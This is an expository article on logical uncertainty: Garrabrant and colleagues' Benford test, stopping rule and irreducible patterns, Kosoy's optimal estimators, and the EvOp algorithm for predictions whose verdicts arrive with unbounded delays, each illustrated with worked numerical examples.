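The 2015 paper by Garrabrant and colleagues solves this with a stopping rule. List the members of a class in order, and run the prover on each in turn with the same budget, T(N) steps. The budget grows with N, the number of the sentence whose probability we want. Count the proofs, A, and the refutations, R. At the first sentence that the prover doesn't settle, stop, and ignore every later member, including any that it could settle. The evidence about the class then consists of the number of verdicts, Q = A + R, and the frequency of proofs among them, F = A/(A + R). (Their learning algorithm applies this rule to many classes and chooses among them.)

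For example, suppose the prover would prove members 1, 2 and 4, refute member 3, leave member 5 undecided and prove members 6 to 10. The rule gives Q = 4 and F = 3/4, whereas skipping only member 5 would give F = 8/9. If member 1 is undecided, F is 0/0. The pseudocode doesn't cover this case, but the natural reading is that the class provides no evidence yet.

The search has decided every sentence before the stopping point, so F is the true frequency for that part of the list. F could still be a poor estimate of the frequency in the rest of the class. If refutations take longer than proofs, the stopping point will usually come just before a false sentence, so where we stop depends on which sentences are true.

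The guarantee therefore comes from an assumption about the class. Garrabrant and colleagues require a bound on the frequency in the first m members for every m from 3 upwards, and not just for one chosen m. If r is the frequency of provable sentences among the first m and p is the probability for the class, then

|r − p| < cK√(log log m)/√m,

where c is a constant for the class. K is the length in bits of a test program that may select some of the members, in which case m counts only those it selects. Because the bound holds at every length, it holds wherever the prover happens to stop.

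Statisticians use the same idea when they want to look at data repeatedly and stop whenever they like. A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, which with high probability all contain the true value. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) includes a short proof that such a sequence remains valid at a stopping time chosen from the data. If the interval at the stopping time misses the true value, at least one interval in the sequence misses it, and the chance of that is small by assumption.

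A stopping time in the technical sense depends only on what we have seen so far. Garrabrant's rule may not meet this condition, because it stops after Q sentences when the next one is undecided, and whether that sentence is undecided may depend on whether it is true. *Universal Inference* (2019) also covers this case, noting that the intervals hold at any random time, even one we choose afterwards. An interval that is reliable only at each separate sample size would not be enough, because we might be more likely to stop at the sizes where it fails.

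For one value of m fixed in advance, the typical gap between r and p shrinks like 1/√m. A bound that holds at every m must be slightly wider, by a factor of √(log log m), which is about 1.4 for a thousand sentences and 1.6 for a million. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) explains that no such bound can shrink faster, because of the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about random sequences.

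The rule works well when difficulty increases along the list. Suppose 60% of an infinite class is true, in no recognisable order, and the n-th sentence takes 2^n steps to prove if it is true and 4^n steps to refute if it is false. With a budget of 2^1,000 steps per sentence, the prover settles true sentences up to the 1,000th and false ones up to the 500th. It finds about 600 proofs and 200 refutations, so if the undecided sentences are left out, the share of true sentences is 0.75. With a budget of 2^2,000, the counts are about 1,200 and 400, and the share is still 0.75.

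With the smaller budget, the stopping rule uses the first 500 sentences and any true ones that follow before the next false one. On average there are 1.5 of these extra sentences, so F is about 301.5/501.5, or 0.601. They still raise F slightly, but their effect shrinks towards zero as the budget grows.

### What the stopping rule costs

The rule can perform badly at a fixed budget. If we put the 1,000 sentences of the first example in random order, the first sentence is undecided 34% of the time, which leaves us with no evidence. On average we get 660/341, or about 1.9, verdicts before stopping, and the chance of getting ten or more is under 2%.

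These few verdicts are as biased toward proofs as before, because each belongs to a settled sentence and so has a 540/660 chance of being a proof. Whenever there is any evidence, F therefore averages 0.82, the same forecast we get by leaving undecided sentences out. This is consistent with the guarantee, because the bound allows large errors when m is small. The rule removes the bias only if the list of verdicts keeps growing as the budget grows.

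If the tenth member of the class is independent, we never get past the ninth, whatever the budget. Garrabrant and colleagues exclude such classes by requiring every member to be provable or refutable, a condition that no program can check in general. A tenth member with an enormous proof also stops us there until the budget is large enough to find the proof.

A slightly longer program can partly avoid this problem by selecting the same class without its tenth member. If the prover eventually settles every sentence in this new class, learning can continue on it. Excluding the n-th member takes only about log2 n extra bits. The method also works for infinitely many exceptions if a quick program can recognise them, but not if the independent sentences follow no recognisable pattern.

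In *Benford Test with Gaps*, Garrabrant says that every method he knew for passing the Benford test depended on stopping in this way. He values the rule because it removes the bias that arises when the length of a proof or refutation is related to the truth of the sentence. But he suspects that the rule prevents these algorithms from being coherent.

### Candidates that run out of time

A similar gap appears when we compare candidate predictors, each with its own time limit. If a candidate is still running when its answer is due, its forecast is missing, even though the verdict may be available. We can't leave such questions out of the score, because a candidate that answered "1 + 1 = 2" and ran forever on everything else would then have a perfect record.

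Garrabrant's post on the target string in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* replaces the missing answer with a random bit, 0 or 1 with equal probability. Another option is to replace it with a forecast of 1/2. Under squared error, the random bit has an average error of 0.5, because it is either completely right or completely wrong, while a forecast of 1/2 always has an error of 0.25. In the class where 60% of sentences are true, the best constant forecast has an average error of 0.24, so a candidate that never answers does almost as well if its missing answers are scored as 1/2.

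The two penalties are the same if we instead score a candidate by the probability it gives to the whole string of correct bits. A random bit matches the correct bit with probability 1/2, and a forecast of 1/2 also gives probability 1/2 to the correct bit. Either way, 20 missing answers multiply the score by 2^(−20), about one in a million.

Under Garrabrant's definition, one slow answer can also make later ones too late to count. A candidate's n-th bit counts only if the candidate prints its first n bits within 2^n steps in total. If the 20th bit takes 2^30 steps and the others are quick, bits 20 through 30 all arrive too late. The candidate gets random bits for these 11 answers, which all match the target with probability 1 in 2,048. Bits from the 31st onwards arrive on time.

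The sampling algorithm in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* softens the time limit by giving each candidate a random multiple of the standard time, with each further multiple half as likely as the one before. A candidate that needs ten times the standard time has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting exactly that multiple. Another post in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes a stricter algorithm, which discards a candidate the first time it fails to print the right bit within its time limit, whether it was wrong or merely slow.

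The paper by Garrabrant and colleagues avoids the choice by using programs to select classes of sentences instead of answering questions. A sentence belongs to a program's class only if the program accepts it in time, so a late acceptance counts as a rejection. No data are missing, because the time limit is part of the definition of the class.

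## Can a predictor learn the right probabilities from the sentences settled so far?

Someone who knows Benford's law can write a program that prints 0.301 for every sentence of the form "the first digit of 3↑^n 3 is a 1". The program would do well on these sentences, but only because its author already knew what to print. It is much harder to build one predictor for all the sentences of ZFC that learns to assign 0.301 to these sentences from those a prover has already settled.

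### The Benford test

Number the sentences φ_1, φ_2 and so on, and let s_n be the number of the sentence "the first digit of 3↑^n 3 is 1". A predictor M takes a number N and returns a probability M(N) for φ_N. Garrabrant and colleagues say that M passes the *Benford test* if M(s_n) approaches log10(2), about 0.301, as n grows.

M also has a time limit. We choose a function T(N), anywhere from N to 3↑^k N for some fixed k, and M may take a number of steps proportional to T(N) × N^4 × log T(N). For any k, the numbers 3↑^n 3 eventually outgrow this limit, so M can't pass the test by computing their digits.

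The limit in the definition runs over different sentences, and M never revises a probability. Coherence in the limit of unlimited thinking time is a different requirement, which would allow any probability for a Benford sentence until the prover settled it. But a predictor can pass the Benford test and still be wrong about any finite number of sentences, including the one about 3↑^3 3.

The program that always prints 0.301 passes this test. To exclude such programs, Garrabrant and colleagues require M to do equally well on every class of sentences whose truth values look like flips of a biased coin, whatever the bias. They therefore need to define what it means for truth values to look like coin flips.

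### Irreducible patterns

Let S be an infinite set of sentence numbers. Garrabrant and colleagues call S an *irreducible pattern* with probability p if it meets three conditions:

1. ZFC proves or refutes φ_N for every N in S.
2. Some program recognises the members of S, taking at most T(N) steps on N.
3. No fast test picks out members of S that are true much more or much less often than p.

The exact form of the third condition is the bound that the stopping rule relied on. If r is the share of provable sentences among the first m members of S that a K-bit test accepts within T(N) steps, then for some constant c that depends only on S, and every m from 3 upwards,

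|r − p| < cK√(log log m)/√m.

With c = 1, a 10-bit test and natural logarithms, r can differ from p by up to 0.149 after 10,000 sentences and up to 0.016 after a million.

The first version of the Benford test would have failed the third condition. It used the numbers A(n) = n↑^n n. When n is a power of 10, A(n) is too, so its first digit is 1. A short program can select these cases, and for them r is 1 instead of 0.301. If the program has 20 bits and c = 1, this difference breaks the bound after about 1,600 cases. Garrabrant explains in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* that he switched to 3↑^n 3 so that the reasonable answer would be the same for every sentence.

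The formula comes from the law of the iterated logarithm, which concerns the gap between mp and the number of heads in m flips of a coin with probability p of heads. The ratio of this gap to √(m log log m) almost surely stays bounded as m grows. It also keeps returning close to √(2p(1 − p)), which is 0.65 for p = 0.301, so no bound that shrinks faster would hold for a real coin.

The bound includes the factor K because there are so many tests. About 2^K programs have K bits, and some of them will pick out an unusual run of flips by luck. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that K widens the bound enough that, if a real coin decided which members of S were provable, S would almost surely be an irreducible pattern.

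Their proof starts with one test and a threshold that the ratio has probability at most ε of ever exceeding. For the ratio to get a little past twice the threshold, it has to exceed the threshold once, and the flips after that point have to do as badly again, which has probability at most ε². Repeating this argument shows that the ratio reaches 2^j times a slightly larger threshold with probability at most ε^(2^j). There are at most 4^(2^j) tests with at least 2^j but fewer than 2^(j+1) bits, so the probability that any of them breaks the bound is at most (4ε)^(2^j). With ε = 1/400, these probabilities are 1%, 0.01%, 0.000001% and so on, which add up to just over 1%. A larger constant c makes the total as small as we like.

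Nobody has proved that the sentences about 3↑^n 3 are an irreducible pattern. That claim is stronger than the conjecture that they follow Benford's law, because it also requires that no fast test can find exceptions. Garrabrant and colleagues assume both.

M passes the *generalised Benford test* if, for every irreducible pattern S with probability p, M(N) approaches p as N grows through the members of S. The test also covers patterns where nothing looks random. For example, putting two negations in front of a provable sentence, then four, then six, and so on, produces a list of provable sentences. The list is an irreducible pattern with probability 1, so to pass, M's probabilities must approach 1 along it.

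### Sampling programs that match the record

Garrabrant modelled his first attempt at a predictor on Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every program able to reproduce the data so far and gives more weight to shorter ones. Because this method has no time limit, it would soon settle on the program that searches for proofs, which gets every answer right but takes far too long.

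*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* therefore adds a time limit to its version, which is the sampling algorithm mentioned earlier. The algorithm draws random programs, favouring short ones, until one matches every verdict so far, then predicts with that program. The programs can toss coins, so a program can answer "true" to 30.1% of the Benford sentences. The algorithm's probability for a sentence is the chance that the program it selects answers "true".

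There is a good argument that a predictor should be able to learn the right probabilities from the settled sentences. Suppose a program tosses a fair coin on each Benford sentence. We can patch it to answer "true" with probability 0.301 on those sentences and leave its other answers alone. With each Benford sentence, the patched program's chance of matching the record then grows relative to the original's by a factor of about 1.085 on average. If the patch adds 100 bits, and each added bit halves a program's chance of being drawn, the better match offsets the added length after about 850 Benford sentences. From then on, most programs that match the record should be patched ones.

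Garrabrant says the method passes a *weak Benford test*, which counts only the Benford sentences, though he had not written up a full proof. He thinks it fails when all the other sentences count too. Scoring programs on the whole record favors those whose answers are jointly correct, so a program can gain by making its answer on one sentence depend on its answer to another. This causes trouble when the program had much less computing time for the earlier answer.

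His example uses three kinds of sentences:

- a_n: "the first digit of A(n) is a 1"
- b_n: "the first digit of A(A(n)) is a 1"
- t_n: "a_n is true if and only if b_n is true"

Let B be 0.301. If a_n and b_n behave like independent flips of the Benford coin, they are both true with probability B² and both false with probability (1 − B)². The right probability for t_n is therefore B² + (1 − B)², or about 0.579.

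Suppose that t_n comes up early, when a program has no time to compute either digit. The best it can do is answer "true" with probability 0.579. Much later b_n comes up, and by then the program has had time to work out a_n. Say that a_n is true. Then t_n and b_n are either both true or both false, so a program that gives them different answers is certain to get one wrong. These are the chances of getting both right:

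| b_n is | Separate guesses | Repeating the answer to t_n |
|---|---|---|
| true | 0.579 × 0.301 = 0.174 | 0.579 |
| false | 0.421 × 0.699 = 0.294 | 0.421 |

Repeating the earlier answer is better in both cases. When a_n is false, reversing the earlier answer has the same advantage. After many such sentences, nearly all the programs that still match the record will repeat or reverse the earlier answer. They answer "true" to b_n 57.9% of the time when a_n is true and 42.1% of the time when it is false. The right probability is 30.1% in both cases, because the first digit of A(n) doesn't help predict the first digit of A(A(n)).

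A commenter on the post worked out these two frequencies but wrongly added that the answers to b_n would still average out to B. Since a_n is true 30.1% of the time, the answers average 0.301 × 0.579 + 0.699 × 0.421, or about 0.47. The method therefore gets the overall frequency wrong as well as the individual cases. Its average squared error on b_n is 0.244, compared with 0.210 for a constant forecast of 0.301 and 0.25 for always answering 1/2.

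The same discussion exposed a flaw in the first version of the example. The full list of sentences also contains a_n, so a program that stores its guess about a_n can use it when answering t_n. The program can then keep all three answers consistent while giving b_n the right frequency. Garrabrant fixed this by shortening the list to b_n and t_n, so that no program has to guess a_n.

He later gave a cleaner example in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*. Let f(n) be a bit that takes 2^n steps to compute and looks to any faster algorithm like the flip of a coin that gives 1 a third of the time. The target string has f(k) in each even position k. Each odd position 2k + 1 has a 1 if exactly one of f(2k + 1) and f(10^k) is 1, and a 0 otherwise. A predictor may spend k² steps on position k.

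For k = 10, the odd position is 21. The predictor has 441 steps there and would need about two million to compute f(21), so it should assign probability 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 to a 1. At position 10^10 it has 10^20 steps, easily enough to compute f(21). The bit there is f(10^10), which equals the bit in position 21 if f(21) is 0 and differs from it if f(21) is 1. The surviving programs therefore either reuse their probability from position 21 or subtract it from 1, so they assign 4/9 or 5/9 to a 1 when the right probability is 1/3.

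Both examples are informal arguments. Garrabrant said in the discussion that he had no proof that the method fails on the full list of sentences, only an argument that it fails on the shortened one. He believed the argument could become an impossibility result for any method that samples programs by their length and the number of answers they get right.

Garrabrant published a possible repair in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* after talking with Benja Fallenstein. The new algorithm answers all the earlier questions again each time it makes a prediction. To predict bit n, it builds a new string of n answers, one at a time, and allows 2^n steps for each, so no answer has to agree with one computed on a smaller budget. Garrabrant reported no positive results about this algorithm and gave it only "a nontrivial chance" of having good properties.

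### A contest between classes

Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm A_{L,T} passes the generalised test. For each sentence φ_N, it searches for a reference class rather than a program that answers every question. The class must contain φ_N, be simple to describe, and have no simple subclass with a different frequency of true sentences.

Programs select the classes. The program X proposes a class, and the program Y challenges it by selecting some of the same sentences. Both must accept φ_N itself, and both must have fewer than log N bits. The stopping rule, applied to the sentences that X and Y both accept, gives Q verdicts, of which a share F are proofs. The score of a probability P is then

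B_N(X, Y, P) = max( K(X), |F − P|√Q / (K(Y)√(log log Q)) ),

where K(X) and K(Y) are the lengths of the programs in bits. A low score is good. The first part penalises complicated classes. The second part compares the gap between F and P with the gap that an irreducible pattern allows, so it stays bounded if P is right and grows with Q if P is wrong. Dividing by K(Y) makes a challenge count for less if it takes a long program to state.

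The algorithm tries every P from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/N. For each P and each challenger Y, it finds the lowest score B_N(X, Y, P) over all X. The highest of these scores over all Y is the overall score of P, and the algorithm returns the P with the lowest overall score. In symbols, the returned P minimises max_Y min_X B_N(X, Y, P).

To see why the challenger is necessary, suppose the odd-numbered members of a class are true half the time and the even-numbered members a tenth of the time, with no further pattern, so that 30% are true overall. Suppose also that φ_N is odd-numbered. P = 0.3 fits the class as a whole, but a challenger that selects the odd-numbered members gets F = 0.5. No simple X can bring that frequency back to 0.3, so the score of P = 0.3 grows without limit as verdicts accumulate. P = 0.5 avoids this because X can answer any challenger by proposing the odd-numbered members.

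The order matters because challengers can also distort F by including easy sentences. A short program could accept all the Benford sentences plus a great many simple truths such as "2 + 2 = 4". If X were a broad class that contained all of these, F would be close to 1. But X is chosen after Y, so it can be the class that contains only the Benford sentences, which excludes the simple truths.

### Numbers in the score

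Suppose that X and Y are both 10 bits long and that 30.1% of the verdicts are proofs. With 10,000 verdicts, the second part of the score is 6.7 times the gap between F and P. With a million verdicts, it is 61.7 times the gap. The score is the larger of this number and K(X), which is 10:

| P | Second part, Q = 10^4 | Score | Second part, Q = 10^6 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 10 | 18.6 | 18.6 |
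| 0.2 | 0.7 | 10 | 6.2 | 10 |
| 0.301 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 10 | 12.3 | 12.3 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 10 | 43.1 | 43.1 |

With 10,000 verdicts, every P gets the same score, so the verdicts have no effect on the answer. With a million, all values of P from 0.139 to 0.463 still tie for the lowest score. The pseudocode tries P in increasing order and keeps the first one with the lowest score, so if these were the only two programs, it would return 0 after 10,000 verdicts and 0.139 after a million. Getting within 0.01 of F would take about 300 million verdicts, or more than 3 trillion with 100-bit programs.

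A statistician who knew that the verdicts came from a coin could estimate its bias to within about 0.005 from 10,000 verdicts. The algorithm needs so many more because the score is never below K(X), and a wrong P doesn't raise the score until the second part exceeds K(X).

The Benford sentences are settled extremely slowly. Unless there is a shortcut, settling the one for n = 10 takes at least as many steps as 3↑^10 3 has digits. If T(N) = 2^N, the prover doesn't get that far until N is about as large as the number left after taking the logarithm of 3↑^10 3 a few times. Until then, X can always reply with the class of Benford sentences alone, because too few of them have been settled to rule out any P.

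The other powers of 3 don't solve this problem, although they supply many more verdicts. The first digit of 3^k is quick to compute when k is not too large, so a challenger can select the powers that begin with a 1, together with the Benford sentences. In this selection, the wide class has a frequency near 1. If the sentences are an irreducible pattern, the theorem guarantees that the algorithm's answers eventually approach 0.301, but this gives us no reason to expect a good answer for any number that people could write down.

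The algorithm is also slow. It tries N + 1 values of P and fewer than N programs each for Y and X, and for each combination it goes through up to N sentences. Each time, it simulates other programs for up to T(N) steps, which takes about T(N) log T(N) steps. Multiplying these gives the limit in the definition of the test, T(N)N^4 log T(N). For N = 1,000 and T(N) = N², this is about 2 × 10^19 steps, or more than 600 years at a billion steps per second, to choose a probability using programs of fewer than 10 bits. Garrabrant and colleagues do not claim that the algorithm is practical, and in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* Garrabrant notes that he made no attempt to optimise the code.

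### Why the algorithm passes

The proof by Garrabrant and colleagues has two halves. Let S be an irreducible pattern with probability p and constant c, and let Z be the program that recognises it.

The first lemma shows that a good P gets a low score. Round p down to a multiple of 1/N and let X be Z. Whatever Y is, the sentences that Z and Y both accept are a selection from S, so the definition of an irreducible pattern keeps F close to p. The second part of the score therefore stays below a constant, C = K(Z) + c, and so does the first part, K(Z). The constant doesn't depend on N, so for every N in S, the lowest overall score is below C. (The printed proof has one inequality sign the wrong way round, but the argument is sound.)

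The second lemma shows that a bad P gets a high score. This time let Y be Z, and suppose that P differs from p by at least ε. A program X of C bits or more already scores at least C, so we only have to consider shorter programs, and there are finitely many of those. Some of them accept only finitely many members of S, so once N is large enough they no longer accept φ_N and drop out. Each of the others shares infinitely many sentences with S. The prover eventually settles every one of these, so Q grows without limit and F approaches p. The second part of the score is at least

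ε√Q/(K(Z)√(log log Q)) − c,

which eventually exceeds C for every remaining program.

The first lemma shows that the P the algorithm returns has an overall score below C. Its score against the challenger Z is therefore also below C, so the second lemma implies that P is within ε of p once N is large enough. Since ε can be as small as we like, the algorithm's answers approach p.

The algorithm doesn't need Z, c or C as inputs, but neither lemma specifies how large N has to be. In the second lemma, with K(Z) = 10, c = 1 and ε = 0.01, the score exceeds C only after about 430 million verdicts. The step in which Q grows without limit also depends on ZFC settling every member of S, so a pattern with independent members has to be treated separately.

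This algorithm can handle the example with b_n and t_n. If each kind of sentence is an irreducible pattern, its answers approach 0.301 for b_n and 0.579 for t_n, because it never compares its answers for different sentences. However, its probabilities need not be consistent with one another. Garrabrant and colleagues did not try to satisfy the probability axioms, even in the limit of unlimited computing power, and they describe combining the axioms with learning the right probabilities as an important next step.

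### Kosoy's optimal estimators

Another way to define the right probability is as the estimate given by the fast program with the smallest average error. *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) opens with a bet on the number plate of a passing car, 7614829, in which a friend offers 10 to 1 that the number is composite. About 6% of numbers this size are prime, and because this one is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, the chance rises to about 22%. The bet is worth taking if the chance is above 1 in 11, or about 9%, so the bettor accepts. The bettor loses, because the number is 271 × 28,099.

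Kosoy prefers questions like this one to arbitrary sentences because anyone can settle a bet on such a question in a time known beforehand. A bet on "there are no odd perfect numbers" might stay open forever. (A perfect number, such as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3, is the sum of its smaller divisors.) Even if somebody found a proof, using it to settle the bet would mean trusting that the axioms are consistent.

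Kosoy's definition uses a probability distribution over questions for each size k, and every question has a correct answer, 1 or 0. An *estimator* is a program that takes k and a question and returns a number, in time at most polynomial in k. It is *optimal* if no other such program has a lower average squared error, except by an amount that shrinks faster than 1/k, 1/k² and every other inverse power of k. MacFie also looks for the function with the lowest average error within a resource bound, but Kosoy compares programs only as k grows, which makes it possible to prove general theorems about them.

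Optimal estimators behave like probabilities. Of the questions to which an estimator gives values between 0.2 and 0.3, between 20% and 30% have the answer yes, up to a small error, as long as these questions aren't too rare. Estimates for exclusive cases add up, and corresponding rules hold for conditional probabilities and independent events. Any two optimal estimators for the same problem give nearly the same answers on average, so once somebody has chosen the distribution, the problem determines the probabilities.

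An optimal estimator doesn't always exist, but Kosoy proves that one does if the program is given *advice*, a short string that depends on k but not on the question. The program doesn't have to compute the advice, so the advice can be the best short program for questions of size k, even though that program may be very hard to find.

Kosoy's estimator needs no extra advice when questions can be generated quickly together with their answers, or with unbiased estimates of the answers. For example, we can multiply two large primes and ask whether the smaller one ends in a 3. We know the answer because we chose the primes, but someone given only the product would have to factor it, and nobody knows a fast way to do better than assigning a probability of 1/4. The estimator generates many such examples, runs every program up to some length on them, and uses the one with the smallest total squared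 error. Like A_{L,T}, it learns by searching through short programs, but it generates its own examples instead of waiting for a prover.

This doesn't help with 3↑^n 3. The original Benford test also fits badly into Kosoy's framework because it has only one question for each n, so a single bit of advice can hold the answer. Kosoy shows that an estimator that is optimal without advice must also do as well as any estimator given a fixed number of advice bits. With one bit for each n, an estimator can make no errors on the Benford sentences, so if no fast program can compute the digits, no estimator without advice is optimal. With advice, the optimal estimator outputs 0 or 1 rather than 0.301.

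Kosoy's forum post *Optimal predictor schemes pass a Benford test* avoids this by using many questions of each size. There are 2^k strings of k bits, far too many for a short advice string to hold all the answers. Let f(x) be the correct answer for the string x, and let A be a fast program that outputs 1 for the strings it accepts and 0 for the rest. The post calls f irreducible with expectation α if, for every such A, the average of (f(x) − α)A(x) shrinks towards zero as k grows. This is the same idea as an irreducible pattern, since no fast test can select strings on which α is noticeably too high or too low.

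The post proves that f is irreducible in this sense exactly when always answering α is optimal. It also proves that a version of Garrabrant's definition, with random tests and a more flexible time limit, implies this kind of irreducibility. Every optimal predictor for such a pattern therefore stays close to α on average.

Kosoy also gives examples in which the right constant depends on a more familiar assumption than the one about 3↑^n 3. Much of cryptography depends on the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If they exist, then always answering 1/2 is optimal for some yes-or-no questions.

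However, closeness on average is a weaker guarantee than the one in Garrabrant's test. There are about 1.1 trillion strings of 40 bits. If a predictor gave probability 0 to a thousand of them and α = 0.301 to the rest, its mean squared distance from α would be less than one in a billion. It could make a thousand such mistakes at every length and still be optimal. The generalised Benford test rules this out because it requires the probabilities to approach p along the whole pattern. The program A_{L,T} meets this requirement.

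## What goes wrong when the answers arrive later and later?

The stopping rule in A_{L,T} deals with late verdicts by ignoring everything after the first missing one. In their paper on unbounded delays, Garrabrant and colleagues study a predictor that has to answer one question after another while the verdicts fall further and further behind. This would happen, for example, if we ran a physics simulator on small environments and tried to predict its results for environments too large to run.

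It is hard to say what probability is correct for a distant digit of π. The paper avoids this problem by replacing the prover with a random process, such as coin flips, so that every question has a true probability.

### Loss, regret and consistency

At each step n, the learner predicts an outcome x_n and receives an observation that reveals a finite number of outcomes, possibly none. The learner can consult a list of other predictors, which the paper calls *forecasters*. A forecaster may abstain from predicting some outcomes.

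The *loss* of a prediction measures its error, and the examples below use squared error. The *regret* of a forecaster after N predictions is its total loss minus the lowest total loss of any forecaster on the list. A forecaster is *consistent* if its expected regret divided by N tends to zero.

Consistency is easy to achieve with a short list of forecasters if every verdict arrives before the next question. A standard method, the exponentially weighted average, gives each forecaster the weight e^(−L/2), where L is its total loss so far, and predicts the weighted average of their probabilities. With three forecasters, the method's total loss never exceeds the best forecaster's by more than 2 ln 3, or about 2.2, however many questions there are.

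### The repeated coin

In the paper's main example, the first outcome is the result of a fair coin flip. The next ten outcomes all equal the result of a second flip, the next hundred all equal the result of a third, and so on. The learner therefore predicts the k-th flip 10^(k−1) times before it finds out the result.

The best prediction is always 0.5, which costs 0.25 each time. We can compare it with two gamblers, one who always gives heads probability 1 and one who always gives it probability 0. Suppose the first five coins land tails, tails, tails, heads and tails. The total losses are then:

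| Coin | Times predicted | Result | Always 0.5 | Always heads | Always tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | tails | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | tails | 2.75 | 11 | 0 |
| 3 | 100 | tails | 27.75 | 111 | 0 |
| 4 | 1,000 | heads | 277.75 | 111 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 10,000 | tails | 2,777.75 | 10,111 | 1,000 |

"Always heads" was wrong about the first three coins, but it has the lowest total loss after the fourth because it was right about that one, and the latest coin always accounts for more than nine tenths of the predictions so far. After N predictions, the gambler who was right about the latest coin has a total loss below N/10, while the optimal forecaster, "always 0.5", has a total loss of N/4. The optimal forecaster's regret is therefore at least 0.15N after every coin.

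No other forecaster can be consistent either. Whatever the forecaster predicts, its expected loss on a fair coin that nobody has seen is at least 0.25, so its expected total loss is at least N/4. At the end of each coin's run, one of the two gamblers always has a total loss below N/10, so the forecaster's expected regret is at least 0.15N and its average regret doesn't tend to zero. A forecaster could match "always heads" alone by copying it, but to match the better of the two gamblers, it would have to guess how each coin will land.

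The argument depends on choosing the best forecaster after the coins have landed. An anonymous reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) believed that the expected regret of "always 0.5" vanishes in this example. That is true if we first average each forecaster's loss over all the ways the coins could land, and then pick the best. On that average, "always heads" loses 0.5 per prediction and the optimal forecaster loses 0.25. Under the paper's definition, we pick the best forecaster in hindsight and average afterwards, and the example works.

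### Weights that shrink

Another reviewer asked why the paper didn't use the exponentially weighted average. Soares (2016) replied in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* that the coin example was designed to show how this method fails. In the table, once the fourth coin's result arrives, "always heads" has a weight about 10^36 times that of "always 0.5". The weighted average then predicts heads with near certainty 10,000 times in a row and loses almost 10,000 when the fifth coin lands tails.

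A natural repair is to give later losses less weight. If we multiply the loss at step n by 1/(10n), every coin gets roughly the same total weight, about 0.23, and the gamblers lose their advantage. But we can change the example so that the k-th coin repeats 10^(10^k) times. Each coin then has about ten times the total weight of the one before, as in the original example without the repair. Weights proportional to 1/(n log n) would fix this version, but even longer runs would make those weights fail too.

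If we knew how the delays would grow, we might be able to choose suitable weights. Garrabrant and colleagues regard this as little better than building the optimal forecaster into the learner.

### Delays that grow slowly

Consistency is sometimes possible even with unbounded delays. Quanrud and Khashabi proved in 2015 that standard methods have regret of at most order √D, where D is the sum of all the delays. If the verdict on question t takes √t steps to arrive, √D is about 26,000 after a million questions, or 0.026 per question, and this average keeps falling. In the coin example, √D is about 0.64N after every coin, so the bound never guarantees a small average regret.

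A 2013 theorem by Joulani, György and Szepesvári gives a similar guarantee if the delays up to step t grow more slowly than t. The reviewer who asked about weighted averages cites this theorem and corrects Garrabrant and colleagues, who had described the work as requiring bounded delays. Neither result helps with the earlier questions about the 10^n-th digits of π, whose delays grow exponentially.

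### How EvOp compares forecasters

The gamblers do well because they can make many predictions about the same coin before any answer arrives. The paper's algorithm, EvOp (for "eventually optimal"), removes this advantage by comparing two forecasters on a sparse selection of questions, each of which comes after the answer to the previous one.

EvOp starts with a numbered list of forecasters f_1, f_2 and so on, which may be infinite. To make a prediction with squared error as the loss, it takes these steps:

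1. For each pair f_i and f_j and each whole number m, find the first question on which their predictions differ by more than 1/m. Skip all later questions until the verdict on this one arrives, then look for the next such question, and continue to the end of the record.
2. Add up the loss of f_i minus the loss of f_j on the selected questions, and subtract an allowance of ε/m² for each question, where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1.
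3. Add i − j − m. The score of f_i is the highest result over all j and m.
4. Among the forecasters that don't abstain on the current question, copy the one with the lowest score.

(The printed pseudocode records the step when a verdict arrives instead of the step when the forecasters made their predictions, but the surrounding text makes the intention clear.)

The term i − j − m favours forecasters near the start of the list and keeps the search finite. When m = 0, EvOp selects no questions, so a comparison with f_1 gives f_i a score of at least i − 1. Once EvOp finds a forecaster with a score of 2, it doesn't need to look beyond f_3.

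In the coin example, EvOp selects one question per coin, so the fifth coin counts no more than the first. The gambler, who always predicts heads, tends to fall behind because that strategy loses 0.5 per coin on average, compared with 0.25 for always predicting 0.5.

This can take a long time. Suppose ε = 1/2, the coins land heads and tails alternately, and the list is "always heads", "always tails", "always 0.5", in that order. "Always 0.5" has a score of 2 throughout, because it is third on the list. "Always heads" starts with a score of 0, and its score first exceeds 2 after 38 coins. EvOp then switches to 0.5, after about 10^37 predictions.

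### What the theorem guarantees

A forecaster is *Bayes-optimal* if every question it answers eventually gets a verdict and each of its predictions has the lowest possible expected loss given the observations so far. With squared error, the second condition means that it always gives the true probability. By the main theorem, if some forecaster on the list is Bayes-optimal on a sequence of questions, then EvOp's predictions on that sequence approach that forecaster's with probability 1.

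The theorem applies to all such sequences at once. For example, one forecaster might answer only questions about π, and another only questions about a certain kind of program. EvOp would learn to follow each forecaster on that forecaster's subject, although its input doesn't specify which one to follow.

If the true probability is p, a forecaster that gives q has an expected extra loss of (q − p)². When the forecaster differs from the optimal one by more than 1/m, this loss is more than 1/m², and the allowance offsets only ε/m² of it. So if the two keep disagreeing by this much, the worse forecaster's score grows without limit.

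The optimal forecaster's score stays bounded because a challenger can overtake it only by luck, and the allowance means that longer comparisons require more luck. Since f_i always has a score of at least i − 1, only finitely many forecasters can stay below the optimal forecaster's bound. These forecasters must eventually agree with the optimal one, so it doesn't matter which of them EvOp copies.

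### Why the list needs an optimal forecaster

The theorem guarantees nothing on questions where every forecaster is imperfect. Suppose forecaster A is better than forecaster B on 99% of questions, and B is better on the remaining 1%. If the first question after each verdict always belongs to that 1%, EvOp compares them only on those questions and prefers B. An optimal forecaster can't lose out this way, because it has the lowest expected loss on each question.

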